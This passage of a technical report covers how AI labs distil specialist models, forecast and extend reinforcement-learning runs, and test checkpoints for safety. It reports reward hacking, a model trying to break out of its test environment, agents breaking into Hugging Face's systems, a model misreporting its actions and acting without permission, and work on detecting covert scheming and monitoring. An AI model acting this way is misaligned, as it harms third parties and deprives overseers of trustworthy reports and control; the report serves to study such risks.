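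DeepSeek also compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000 entries, rather than only for the token the student wrote. Comparing only that one token takes little compute, but the result is noisy and can make training unstable. Storing the full list of probabilities for each position would have taken too much space, so DeepSeek's engineers saved the result of the teacher's last internal calculation and recomputed the list from it when needed. They kept the teachers' weights in central storage and loaded each teacher only while it was in use. In its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company credits these and other engineering changes with "substantially accelerating the iteration cycle for model releases", but gives no figure for the time saved.

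NVIDIA kept the mixed run and added specialists afterwards. It first trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with RL on all the available kinds of task, and the resulting model became the student. NVIDIA then trained more than ten teachers and distilled them into the student in two rounds. Some of the second-round teachers started from the improved student, while others were carried over from the first round. For subjects without a specialist, the student from the mixed run served as its own teacher, which helped preserve its existing abilities.

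The teachers' training differed widely. The software specialist went through fine-tuning and two kinds of RL, the last of which allowed up to 200 turns per problem, while the search specialist had only fine-tuning. In a mixed run, slow software tasks can hold up quicker ones. Separate runs let each team work at the speed of its own tasks.

### Specialists and the deadline

In one mixed run, a team can't change its grading program without interrupting everyone else's training. Ma and colleagues argue that the whole run must then start over, though this may overstate the problem, since teams can often resume from a checkpoint. With specialists, only the team that made the change loses time.

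In the invented 16-week calendar, the eight weeks of RL could become six weeks of specialist training, in weeks 3 to 8, and two weeks of distillation. Suppose the coding team finds a serious fault at the end of week 5 and has to start again. By the end of week 8, its specialist has had only three weeks of training, while the others have had six. The lab can use the half-trained coding specialist, or leave it out and let the student act as its own teacher for coding. The restart doesn't affect the other skills, and the coding specialist can continue training for the next version.

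None of these labs has reported dropping a specialist to meet a date, but Ma and colleagues updated a model in only some of its domains. After the first round of distillation, they trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the improved student and distilled those, without training a new software engineering specialist. The student's share of the specialists' original gains rose from 94 to 99 per cent, and its software score barely changed, from 50.4 to 50.2. A lab could handle a late specialist in much the same way, by distilling it in a later round.

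The method also suits large organizations. In the Interconnects discussion, Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who worked with him on Olmo 3, said a lab can add teams by giving each one a domain. Lambert thought the Olmo recipe had stayed simple partly because the Allen Institute couldn't grow this way.

Training specialists in parallel takes chips for all of them at once, so a lab with a small cluster may have to train some of them one after another. This is less of a problem on a large cluster, where several runs can make better use of the chips than one can. The specialists also take up memory when they serve as teachers during distillation, though the computation they need is manageable. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 250-billion-parameter model with twelve teachers, notes that the amount of grading doesn't grow with the number of teachers, because each attempt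 goes to just one. Ma and colleagues found that the teachers added almost no time, because they graded finished attempts while the student was writing others.

The specialists should also come from the same checkpoint as the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen model, the student's mathematics scores ended up about where they had started on one test and lower on the other. In a variant of the method that compared more tokens at each position, training collapsed after about 18 steps and the student could solve almost nothing. A lab whose mathematics specialist is late therefore can't safely substitute whichever strong model is available. The specialist teams also all have to wait for the shared checkpoint, so a delay to it delays every team.

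Distillation then adds a stage that can't finish until the lab has chosen its teachers, and the lab also has to decide when to stop it. In NVIDIA's report on a later model, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), scores improved at different rates during distillation, and some peaked within a few steps and then declined. The best checkpoint for one skill may be poor for another, and the lab has to choose between them shortly before the final safety tests. NVIDIA used distillation for Super but skipped it for Lightning.

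Many labs don't use this method. According to Interconnects, the report on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 doesn't mention it, and Zhipu trained GLM-5 in separate RL stages for reasoning, work with tools and general use. Microsoft trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, but combined them by fine-tuning on their answers and finished with another RL run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their recipes, so it is unclear how much of this applies to them.

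### The version about to ship and the next one

Once a lab has chosen a checkpoint to release, safety training and testing need people and time, but usually far fewer chips than the RL run did. The lab can use the remaining chips to continue the RL run on a separate branch for the next version, as Lambert described.

OpenAI was working on both when it restarted a large RL run days before Astra's release. After a security incident in July 2026, it had paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back the larger runs for future versions for longer, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

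In this case, OpenAI delayed the large runs for later versions while continuing work on the version closest to customers. It attributed this order to safety requirements and did not mention a shortage of chips, so the episode doesn't show how the company normally divides its compute. The delay affects a later release, for which customers may not yet have a date.

Parallel branches also make frequent releases possible. In the invented calendar, a checkpoint from the end of week 10 reaches customers at the end of week 16, after six weeks of safety training, testing and launch preparation. Suppose the lab wants four more weeks of RL in each later version. It can let the RL run continue during those six weeks, or stop the run and restart it after each release:

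| | RL continues on a separate branch | RL stops until each release |
|---|---|---|
| First release | Week 16 | Week 16 |
| Second release | Week 20 | Week 26 |
| Third release | Week 24 | Week 36 |

With a separate branch, customers get a new version every four weeks instead of every ten, although each version still takes six weeks to prepare after its RL ends. The lab therefore has two versions in safety training, testing or launch preparation for two weeks out of every four, and one and a half on average. A lab that releases more often without hiring more testers has to give each version less attention.

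Training on one branch doesn't carry over to the other, so if the lab gives the week-10 checkpoint its safety training, it has to repeat that training on the next checkpoint from the copy that continued with RL. Specialists could save some of this effort. Xiaomi's teachers included one for safety, and NVIDIA trained one to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents and other material the model reads. Since NVIDIA reused some first-round teachers in its second round, a lab could probably reuse a safety teacher for a closely related successor, though it would still have to check the result.

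A long series of releases can come from the same base model. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series to that point, and that 18 months of improvements had come from post-training alone. OpenAI has not published this history, but it is consistent with The Next Web's report on GPT-5.5's new base model.

Eventually the lab will want to move to a new base model, and the specialists trained from the old one may then be poor teachers. Ma and colleagues' failed substitution doesn't settle this, because it used a teacher that was both larger and differently trained. If the lab has to train new specialists, the new model may at first be worse than the latest version of the old one at tasks that depend heavily on RL. The lab can keep releasing improved versions of the old model until the new one is ready, but it has to pay for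 RL on both.

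## Stopping or extending a reinforcement-learning run

In the invented 16-week calendar, the RL run has used its eight weeks when the research team asks for two more. The decision depends partly on how much the model would improve in those two weeks, which the team can forecast from the run's scores so far.

The simplest forecast extends the recent trend in a straight line. It tends to be too high, because scores usually rise more slowly late in a run.

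### Predicting the rest of a run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a better method, with much of the work done at Meta. They found that the scores from a stable run follow an S-shaped curve:

**Score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)**

- C is the compute the RL run has used so far.
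- R₀ is the score at the start of RL.
- A is the asymptote, the score that the curve approaches but never passes.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, A − R₀.
- B sets how steep the curve is. With a higher B, the score rises faster around Cmid and gets close to the asymptote sooner.

The researchers kept 1,000 mathematics problems out of training and used them to test the model. Every 100 training steps (a step is one update of the model's weights), they gave the model 16 attempts at each problem and recorded the share it got right. They left out scores from the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because scores rise quickly then and don't yet follow the curve. To fit the curve, they tried many combinations of A and Cmid, found the best B for each, and kept the combination whose curve was closest to the recorded scores.

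Their largest test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours had an asymptote of 64.5 per cent, and scores from the second half stayed close to the curve. Refitting it to the whole run raised the asymptote only to 65.5 per cent. In a second test, on Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours still matched the scores at 45,000. Extending a run from eight weeks to ten adds only a quarter to its length, a much smaller extrapolation than in either test.

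The forecast depends heavily on the formula. Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law, a simpler curve without the S shape. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the same first half of the 8-billion-parameter run, it gave an asymptote of 100 per cent. Leaving out more of the early scores lowered the asymptote to 74 per cent, still about 9 points too high. A team using the power law would have expected large gains that did not occur.

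Even the better curve works only if the model, the tasks and the training method stay the same, so a team that changes its grading program during a run has to collect new scores before it can trust a forecast. The curve also predicts scores only on problems like the ones in training. In some runs that used few problems per update, scores on the held-out problems kept rising while scores on outside tests stalled.

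Forecasting from a fitted curve also requires a stable run. The researchers' starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers were running past the length limit. A curve fitted before that point might have shown no sign of the coming breakdown.

The tests covered mathematics and some coding. Khatri and colleagues left tasks with many rounds of tool use, such as long software problems, for future work. It is unclear whether Meta has used the method on its own products.

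### A worked example

Suppose the run in the invented calendar starts at a score of 30 per cent and has an asymptote of 70 per cent, with B equal to 1 and Cmid equal to four weeks of compute. After eight weeks, Cmid / C is 0.5, and the score is 30 + 40/1.5, or 56.7 per cent.

| Weeks of RL | Score | Gain over the previous two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.0% | |
| 6 | 54.0% | 4.0 points |
| 8 | 56.7% | 2.7 points |
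| 10 | 58.6% | 1.9 points |
| 12 | 60.0% | 1.4 points |

The two extra weeks would therefore add 1.9 points. A straight line through the scores at weeks 6 and 8 predicts a gain of 2.7 points, and by week 12 the line is 2 points too high.

The team has to estimate the asymptote, and the estimate will be slightly wrong. When Khatri and colleagues ran the same recipe three times, the fitted asymptotes differed enough that they adopted a margin of error of 2 points either way. If a lab wants to reach 60 per cent before it ships, perhaps because a rival's model scores about that, and the other values stay the same, the run needs 10 weeks with an asymptote of 72 per cent, 12 weeks with 70 and 15 weeks with 68. A lab extending an eight-week run will therefore schedule two more weeks when it needs seven if it assumes an asymptote of 72 and the true value is 68.

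That danger is greatest when the lab plans before the run or near its start. By week 8 the lab has real scores, and any plausible curve must fit them. If the team adjusts B and Cmid so that the curves for 68 and 72 both pass through 50.0 per cent at week 4 and 56.7 per cent at week 8, the curves reach 60 per cent after 12.3 and 11.8 weeks, less than four days apart.

At that stage, an error in the scores can throw off the forecast more than an error in the asymptote. If the asymptote is 70 and the true score at week 8 is 57.7 instead of 56.7, the run reaches 60 per cent after 10.3 weeks. If the true score is 55.7, it takes 14.8 weeks. A real forecast is less sensitive to such errors because it uses dozens of scores instead of two. Even so, testing the existing checkpoints more carefully can improve a forecast more than refining the estimate of the asymptote.

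### Why some runs level off early

Published findings differ on how long RL keeps improving a model. In *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, a widely used RL method. In GRPO, the model attempts each question several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average.

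All four models improved slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. The constants in the researchers' fitted curve imply that about 98 per cent of the improvement came in the first fifth of training. The researchers recommend stopping early but are inconsistent about when. In the abstract, they say that gains become negligible at about 80 per cent of one pass through the data, but in the discussion they say that a team can stop after 20 or 30 per cent of training without losing much.

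The contrary evidence comes mainly from NVIDIA. Its paper *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was still improving after more than 3,000 steps. The company reported that the version from 3,000 steps was more accurate overall than the one from 2,000, although it had trained with half the length limit. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a related NVIDIA experiment, reports improvements over baseline models of 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in coding and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. Those figures cover all of training, so they don't show how much of the improvement came late.

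NVIDIA was testing its own method, so it had an interest in the result. But the 8-billion-parameter run by Khatri and colleagues stayed stable for all 7,400 steps, which also suggests that an early plateau isn't inevitable.

The supply of useful tasks is a more likely cause of the difference than model size, because NVIDIA's model was smaller than any of the four that levelled off. GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for its group, so if a model makes eight attempts at a question and gets them all right or all wrong, the training program has no attempt to favour. Nimmaturi and colleagues used a single mathematics dataset, and as a model improves, more of the questions in a fixed set become too easy for it to learn from. NVIDIA used five kinds of task and discarded questions on which the attempts were all right or all wrong. Khatri and colleagues raised their asymptote by permanently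 dropping any question the model had got right at least 90 per cent of the time.

How freely the model can change may matter too. Nimmaturi and colleagues compressed their models and trained only a small set of added weights so that everything would fit on one GPU. Many RL methods also penalize the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. If the reference never changes, the penalty can hold the model back more and more as it improves. NVIDIA replaced the reference with the current model every 200 to 500 steps. None of these studies changed one factor at a time across both set-ups, so each factor's contribution is unknown.

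A flat curve can therefore mean that the recipe has stopped working, even if the model could still learn more. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised the asymptote from 52 to 61 per cent just by computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision. A team whose scores have stopped rising may do better to spend a few days looking for such a fault than to train for two more weeks with the same settings. Early scores can also make a good recipe look bad. Runs that used more problems per update started more slowly but finished higher, so a lab comparing two runs after a few days could easily have stopped the better one.

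Further training can also make a model worse. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tracks a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model during a form of distillation in which the model is its own teacher. The model's average score on four sets of competition mathematics problems rose from 34.0 to 35.9 per cent by step 50, then fell to 30.9 per cent by step 250. The decline is a reason to keep old checkpoints and be ready to go back to one, although this was not ordinary RL.

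### Olmo 3.1: an extension after release

Olmo 3.1 Think is the clearest public example of an extended RL run. The Allen Institute released the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model on 20 November 2025, after 750 steps of RL. The team then resumed the run with the same tasks for 21 days and stopped at 2,300 steps. It announced the improved model on 12 December, 22 days after the original release.

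The extension would have cost about $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assume. They estimate that everything up to the first release cost $2.75 million.

The scores below are percentages. AIME 2025 and OMEGA test mathematics, ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, IFBench measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval measures the quality of its replies in ordinary conversation.

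| Test | Start of RL | Step 750 (Olmo 3) | Step 2,300 (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFBench | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety tests | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

On AIME 2025, the first 750 steps added 1.8 points and the next 1,550 added 5.6. The extension was about twice as long as the original run and brought three times the gain, so progress on that test had not slowed. Someone looking only at the AIME score at step 750 would have had little reason to continue. Scores on ZebraLogic followed a similar pattern, while gains on OMEGA slowed.

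The results are less impressive in other areas. In the announcement, Ettinger and colleagues also claimed better coding, but in their report none of the three coding scores changed by more than 0.3 points. AlpacaEval fell by 5.1 points. The largest capability gain, 20.5 points, was on IFBench, a test similar to the training tasks, which included instructions from IFBench's own training set. The safety score rose by nearly 15 points even though the RL tasks had no safety category. The cause is unclear, and a change that large would be a reason to repeat the safety tests, even when it is an improvement.

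AIML-TUDA, a research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, tried much the same thing with the 7-billion-parameter model. *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* reports that after another 1,850 steps on the original tasks, instruction-following had risen by 6.6 points and safety by 3.8, but mathematics had fallen by 0.5 and open-ended chat by 10.5. The model had already had about 1,500 steps of RL, twice as many as the larger one, so it may have been closer to its asymptote in mathematics when the extension began. A lab therefore can't assume that an extension will help one model because it helped another in the same family.

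Ettinger and colleagues stopped at 2,300 steps because of limited compute, and wrote that performance "had not yet fully saturated". They didn't have to choose between an early release and a better model, because people could use Olmo 3 for those three weeks and then get the improvements as an update.

### When an extension is worth the delay

A lab should extend a run for as long as the next week's expected gain is worth more than a week's delay. In the worked example, where B is 1, the curve gives the weekly gain at any point:

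**Gain per week = (A − R₀) × Cmid / (C + Cmid)² = 160 / (C + 4)²**

After eight weeks of RL, the model is gaining about 1.1 points a week. Suppose the lab considers a week's delay as bad as losing one point of score. The gain falls to one point a week at about 8.6 weeks, so the lab should extend the run by four or five days. If a week's delay is only as bad as losing half a point, the best stopping time is 13.9 weeks. If it is as bad as losing two points, the lab should have stopped after 4.9 weeks.

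This rule is also less sensitive to errors in the asymptote than a target score is. If each week of delay counts as a loss of one point, the best time to stop is 8.3 weeks with an asymptote of 68 and 9.0 weeks with one of 72. The same error moved the date for reaching 60 per cent from 10 weeks to 15, so a lab that promises to ship when the model reaches a certain score can't predict the release date well.

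The cost of delay is harder to estimate. It depends partly on how much of a short lead the lab would lose by waiting. The value of an extra point also varies. Two points that take a model past its main competitor may be worth a great deal, while the next two may bring in hardly any customers. The lab also has to count what it could have used the chips for instead, such as training the next version or serving customers.

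These sums treat delay as the only way to get the later gains. But a lab can often ship the current checkpoint and continue the run on a separate branch, as the Olmo team in effect did. In the invented calendar, each version takes six weeks from the end of its RL to general release, which gives the following comparison:

| | Delay the release | Ship first, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Available from the end of week 16 | Nothing new | The 56.7% model |
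| Available from the end of week 18 | The 58.6% model | The 58.6% model |
| Rounds of safety training and testing | One | Two |

Customers get the better model on the same day under both plans. Shipping first also gives them a new model two weeks earlier, but the lab has to repeat safety training, testing and launch work for the update. If the forecast gains don't appear, the lab can cancel the update, having wasted some compute but not delayed its first release.

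Delaying makes more sense when the lab has too few testers to evaluate two versions at once, or when the current checkpoint is too weak to release. Meta's Avocado may have been such a case in March 2026, when a disappointing release could have hurt the reputation of a new research group. A small update two weeks after launch can also annoy business customers, who may have to retest their own software each time the model changes.

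### Late gains that mislead

Late gains are improvements that appear when a run continues past its planned end. Before delaying a release for them, a lab needs to know whether the model has actually improved or only scores higher.

One danger is reward hacking, in which the model learns to get rewards without doing the task properly. For example, if a program grades code by running a few tests, the model may learn to write code that recognizes those tests and returns the expected answers. A longer run gives the model more chances to find such a trick, and once the trick earns rewards, training makes it more common. The score then rises, which can look just like real progress.

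This could happen in parts of the Olmo recipe. For instruction-following tasks, the grading program gives a reward of 1 if the answer meets every stated condition and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't check whether the answer is useful. For chat, another language model grades the replies. About a fifth of the RL tasks were chat tasks, yet the AlpacaEval score fell throughout RL. The model may have learned to write in ways that one judge model scored highly and another scored low, or training on other tasks may have made its conversation worse, and the scores alone don't show which. AIML-TUDA describes the larger fall in its own model as a known downside of long training with automatic grading.

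A lab can guard against reward hacking by testing with tasks and graders that it didn't use in training, and by having people read some of the answers. If the training score keeps rising while the scores from these checks stay flat, extending the run probably isn't worth delaying the release.

Scores can also rise because answers get longer. A model often gets more questions right when it writes more reasoning first, but it becomes slower and more expensive to use. In the self-distillation experiment, the Qwen model's best average score was 1.9 points above its starting score, and its answers at that point were 28 per cent longer. Khatri and colleagues found that raising the length limit in training from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher asymptote. That may be worthwhile if customers will pay for the extra tokens. To control length, NVIDIA penalized long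 answers during only some parts of its run. Comparing two checkpoints under the same limit on answer length is a simple way to see how much of a gain remains.

Some late gains are noise. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same checkpoint scores slightly differently each time it is tested. Ettinger and colleagues measured this variation by testing 14 models three times each. Scores typically varied by about 1.5 points (one standard deviation) on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 0.5 on AIME 2024 and 0.3 on LiveCodeBench. The difference between two checkpoints' scores is noisier by a factor of √2, so its standard deviation on GPQA is about 2.1 points. The lab in the worked example expects to gain 1.9 points from two more weeks, which would be hard to detect on GPQA but obvious on LiveCodeBench. Olmo 3.1's drop of 1.4 points on GPQA could also easily be noise.

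Repeating a test reduces the noise slowly. Nine runs of GPQA would cut the variation from 1.5 points to about 0.5. Repeated runs take a lot of compute when the model reasons at length, and evaluation used 10 to 20 per cent of the Olmo team's compute while the team was developing its recipe. Using many questions and many attempts at each also reduces the noise. With 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, as in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, random variation in the model's answers adds at most about 0.4 points.

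Choosing the best of many checkpoints makes noise look like progress. If a lab tests eight equally good weekly checkpoints once each on GPQA, the highest score will on average be about 2.1 points above their true level, just by luck. That is more than the gain the lab expects from extending the run. Each checkpoint from an extension is another chance at a lucky score, so the best score so far will tend to rise even after the model has stopped improving.

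The remedy is to pick the checkpoint with one set of results and then test it again, preferably on different questions. The new score will usually be a little lower and closer to the truth. The lab should test the last checkpoint from before the extension in the same way, because the decision depends on the difference between their scores.

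## Testing a model that is still being trained

Safety tests measure one checkpoint, and further training produces a different one. The difference is often small, but a lab can't count on that, as the unexpected jump in Olmo 3.1's safety score showed. A lab that extends a run after planning its tests has to decide whether results from an older checkpoint still apply and how much testing the new version needs.

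### Fitting the tests around a longer run

In the invented calendar, extending the run by two weeks without moving the release date cuts the time for tests and staged access from three weeks to one, week 15. Staged access is itself partly a test, because selected customers find problems that staff missed.

The lab can move general release to week 18 and keep the full three weeks of testing. It can keep the release date and test for one week. Or it can give the week-10 checkpoint its safety training on schedule and test that version in weeks 13 to 15, while the run continues on another copy. In week 15, the testers would also recheck the version that will ship.

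These plans differ most in how well they catch rare faults. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one in every 1,000 long tasks, and the testers can run and examine 1,000 tasks a week on each version. The chance of missing the fault in n tasks is 0.999ⁿ, or about 37 per cent after one week and 5 per cent after three.

| Plan | General release | Chance of finding a fault that the week-10 checkpoint already had | Chance of finding a fault that the extension introduced |
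|---|---|---|---|
| Move the date | End of week 18 | 95% | 95% |
| Test the week-10 checkpoint, then recheck the final one | End of week 16 | 98% | 63% |
| Shorten the tests | End of week 16 | 63% | 63% |

Testing the earlier checkpoint finds old faults well but is no better than a shortened test at finding new ones. It also has an advantage not shown in the table. If testers find a fault in week 13, the team can still change the final version's safety training, which runs until the end of week 14. Under the other plans, the main tests start only after safety training has ended.

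But this plan needs enough people and chips to prepare two versions, and it leaves almost no time for repairs if the recheck goes badly. A lab that finds a new fault in week 15 will probably have to delay the release or ship the model with restrictions.

Rechecking a model is quickest when a program can repeat the tests. Before Astra's release, OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) found in earlier rounds of testing to check that its defences still covered them, and began searching for new ones. That search takes longer than repeating old tests and has no obvious end.

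Even a full set of tests can miss a new kind of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It used the failures to write new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Another week of the old tests might not have revealed those failures, so when a longer RL run teaches a model to work for longer, testers may need different tests as well as more time.

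### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published results for two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

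AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier one had failed to complete Cooling Tower, getting stuck in the ordinary computer systems before it reached the industrial equipment.

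Three complete attacks in ten attempts show that the earlier checkpoint could take over a small network with no active defenders. But ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 3 successes out of 10 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, and 6 out of 10 with a rate from 26 to 88 per cent.

The two ranges overlap so much that the difference on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If the checkpoints were equally capable, chance would split their nine successes in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as six and three about 37 per cent of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent. At its limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 4.2 billion tokens per checkpoint. Attempts can run at the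 same time, so the larger test would mainly need more computing power rather than more weeks.

Failures are also weak evidence that a model can't do something. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Ruling out a dangerous ability therefore takes many more attempts than demonstrating it. A lab can learn more from each attempt by recording partial progress. The earlier Mythos checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Such averages can reveal a difference between models when complete successes are too rare to show it.

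The newer checkpoint did better on both simulations, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement than the result on The Last Ones alone. AISI concluded that "later iterations of the same model can also meaningfully change our estimates". But it did not say what training happened between the checkpoints, so these results can't show how much two extra weeks of RL would change a model.

Outside testers and users can have different versions of a model. AISI described its first round as pre-deployment testing, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to partners. Epoch AI similarly distinguishes between an early version of Mythos Preview, taken from an internal checkpoint, and a much stronger April version that went to participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited-access programme. If these are the same two versions, which seems likely, the partners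 were using a stronger model than the one in AISI's first results.

The difference also confused comparisons between companies' models. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos checkpoint and half as many as the newer one. Epoch AI suggests that the two versions help explain why some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5.

A later version can also behave worse. But on 1 September 2026, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best did what people intended. OpenAI had given Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none.

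Before the end of that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model did worse than Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Predictions based on Astra's results would have been wrong about both behaviours.

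### How long outside testers get, and with which version

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for some safety tests, compared with months for earlier models. A former employee objected that the company tested checkpoints that differed from the models it released. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the released models.

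That reply may have been right about those models, but it can't serve as a general rule. A lab has to measure whether two checkpoints are essentially the same, and the Mythos results show how many attempts that can take. Automation saves time on tests with clear answers, but it helps less when an expert has to spend days looking for a new way to misuse a model.

Some testers have since received more time and earlier access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will get selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, and the computing power to run their own tests.

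Apollo will look for signs that OpenAI's models work secretly against the company's intentions. It will assess whether training rewarded this behaviour, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI's monitors would detect it. Access to training checkpoints could help answer the first question, because testers can check whether the behaviour appeared at a particular stage, whereas in a finished model they can see only the result.

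Four months is much longer than the three weeks in the invented calendar, but Apollo won't spend all of it on one release candidate. A lab that releases a new version every month would ship several before the project ended. The arrangement therefore seems better suited to finding faults in how OpenAI trains its models than to approving each version. The newsletter's author welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

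Testers may also see a version of the model that ordinary customers will never get. OpenAI (2026) said in August that some outside cybersecurity tests use configurations with weaker safeguards, so that testers can measure what the model itself can do. Such a test helps a lab judge how much harm could follow if the safeguards failed. Testers need the safeguards switched on to find out what customers can make the model do. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checkpoint was tested and which safeguards were in place.

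### When a company has to test again

Safety frameworks are the policies in which AI companies say how they will handle severe risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early edition found that companies typically planned tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. But a plan to test during training doesn't settle how much extra training should lead to a new test.

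OpenAI's original framework, from 2023, called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods. A two-week extension would fall far short of a doubling. Even if eight weeks of RL had used as much compute as pretraining, two more weeks would raise the total by only 12.5 per cent. The Olmo extension, which changed the model's safety score so much, would also have fallen far short.

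OpenAI has since adopted its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that it has released and, for some risks, models that only its staff use. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety reports if post-training changes a model's capabilities or a new connection to other software increases the risk. For its most capable models, it must also consider at least every six months whether the reports need updating.

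This fits RL better, because a small amount of training can sometimes change a model a great deal. But a lab can only detect a change in capabilities by testing for it. It needs at least a short set of tests to run on every new checkpoint, and it must decide in advance how large a difference will trigger full testing. Noise makes that threshold hard to set. With ten attempts per checkpoint, a threshold low enough to catch a real rise in success rate from 30 to 60 per cent would also trigger full testing many times when it wasn't needed.

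Another approach is to require a review whenever a model gets wider access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divided a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and described "requiring a safety review to advance to the next stage". OpenAI had already introduced "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment" for Astra. Under such a rule, a new checkpoint should need its own reviews even if an earlier version is already public. Reviewers still have to judge how many of the earlier version's results they can reuse.

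OpenAI said that its new requirements slow releases. In the invented calendar, a review before internal use could happen during the RL run if staff used an early checkpoint. The review before external release needs results for the release candidate, so a delay to that review is much more likely to move the release date.

### Why testing moved into training

Older safety plans focused on what customers might do with a finished model. During RL, models now get tools, such as the ability to run code, and thousands of chances to use them before anyone has chosen a release candidate. A capable model could therefore cause harm during training or safety testing.

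In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI also reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. The labs also had to control the environments in which they trained and tested their models, because testing the release candidate more thoroughly would not have prevented incidents that took place during tests.

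OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. A lab following these rules therefore has to find out before training ends whether a model is approaching the Critical level.

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. After more tests, it confirmed the rating on 1 September, 25 days later. If OpenAI had waited for the final version before running those tests, it would have had less time to build the safeguards and would have done more of Astra's training without them.

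OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a new monitoring system. The system covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI previously monitored frontier RL runs and internal use, but not every training run or test that involved tools.

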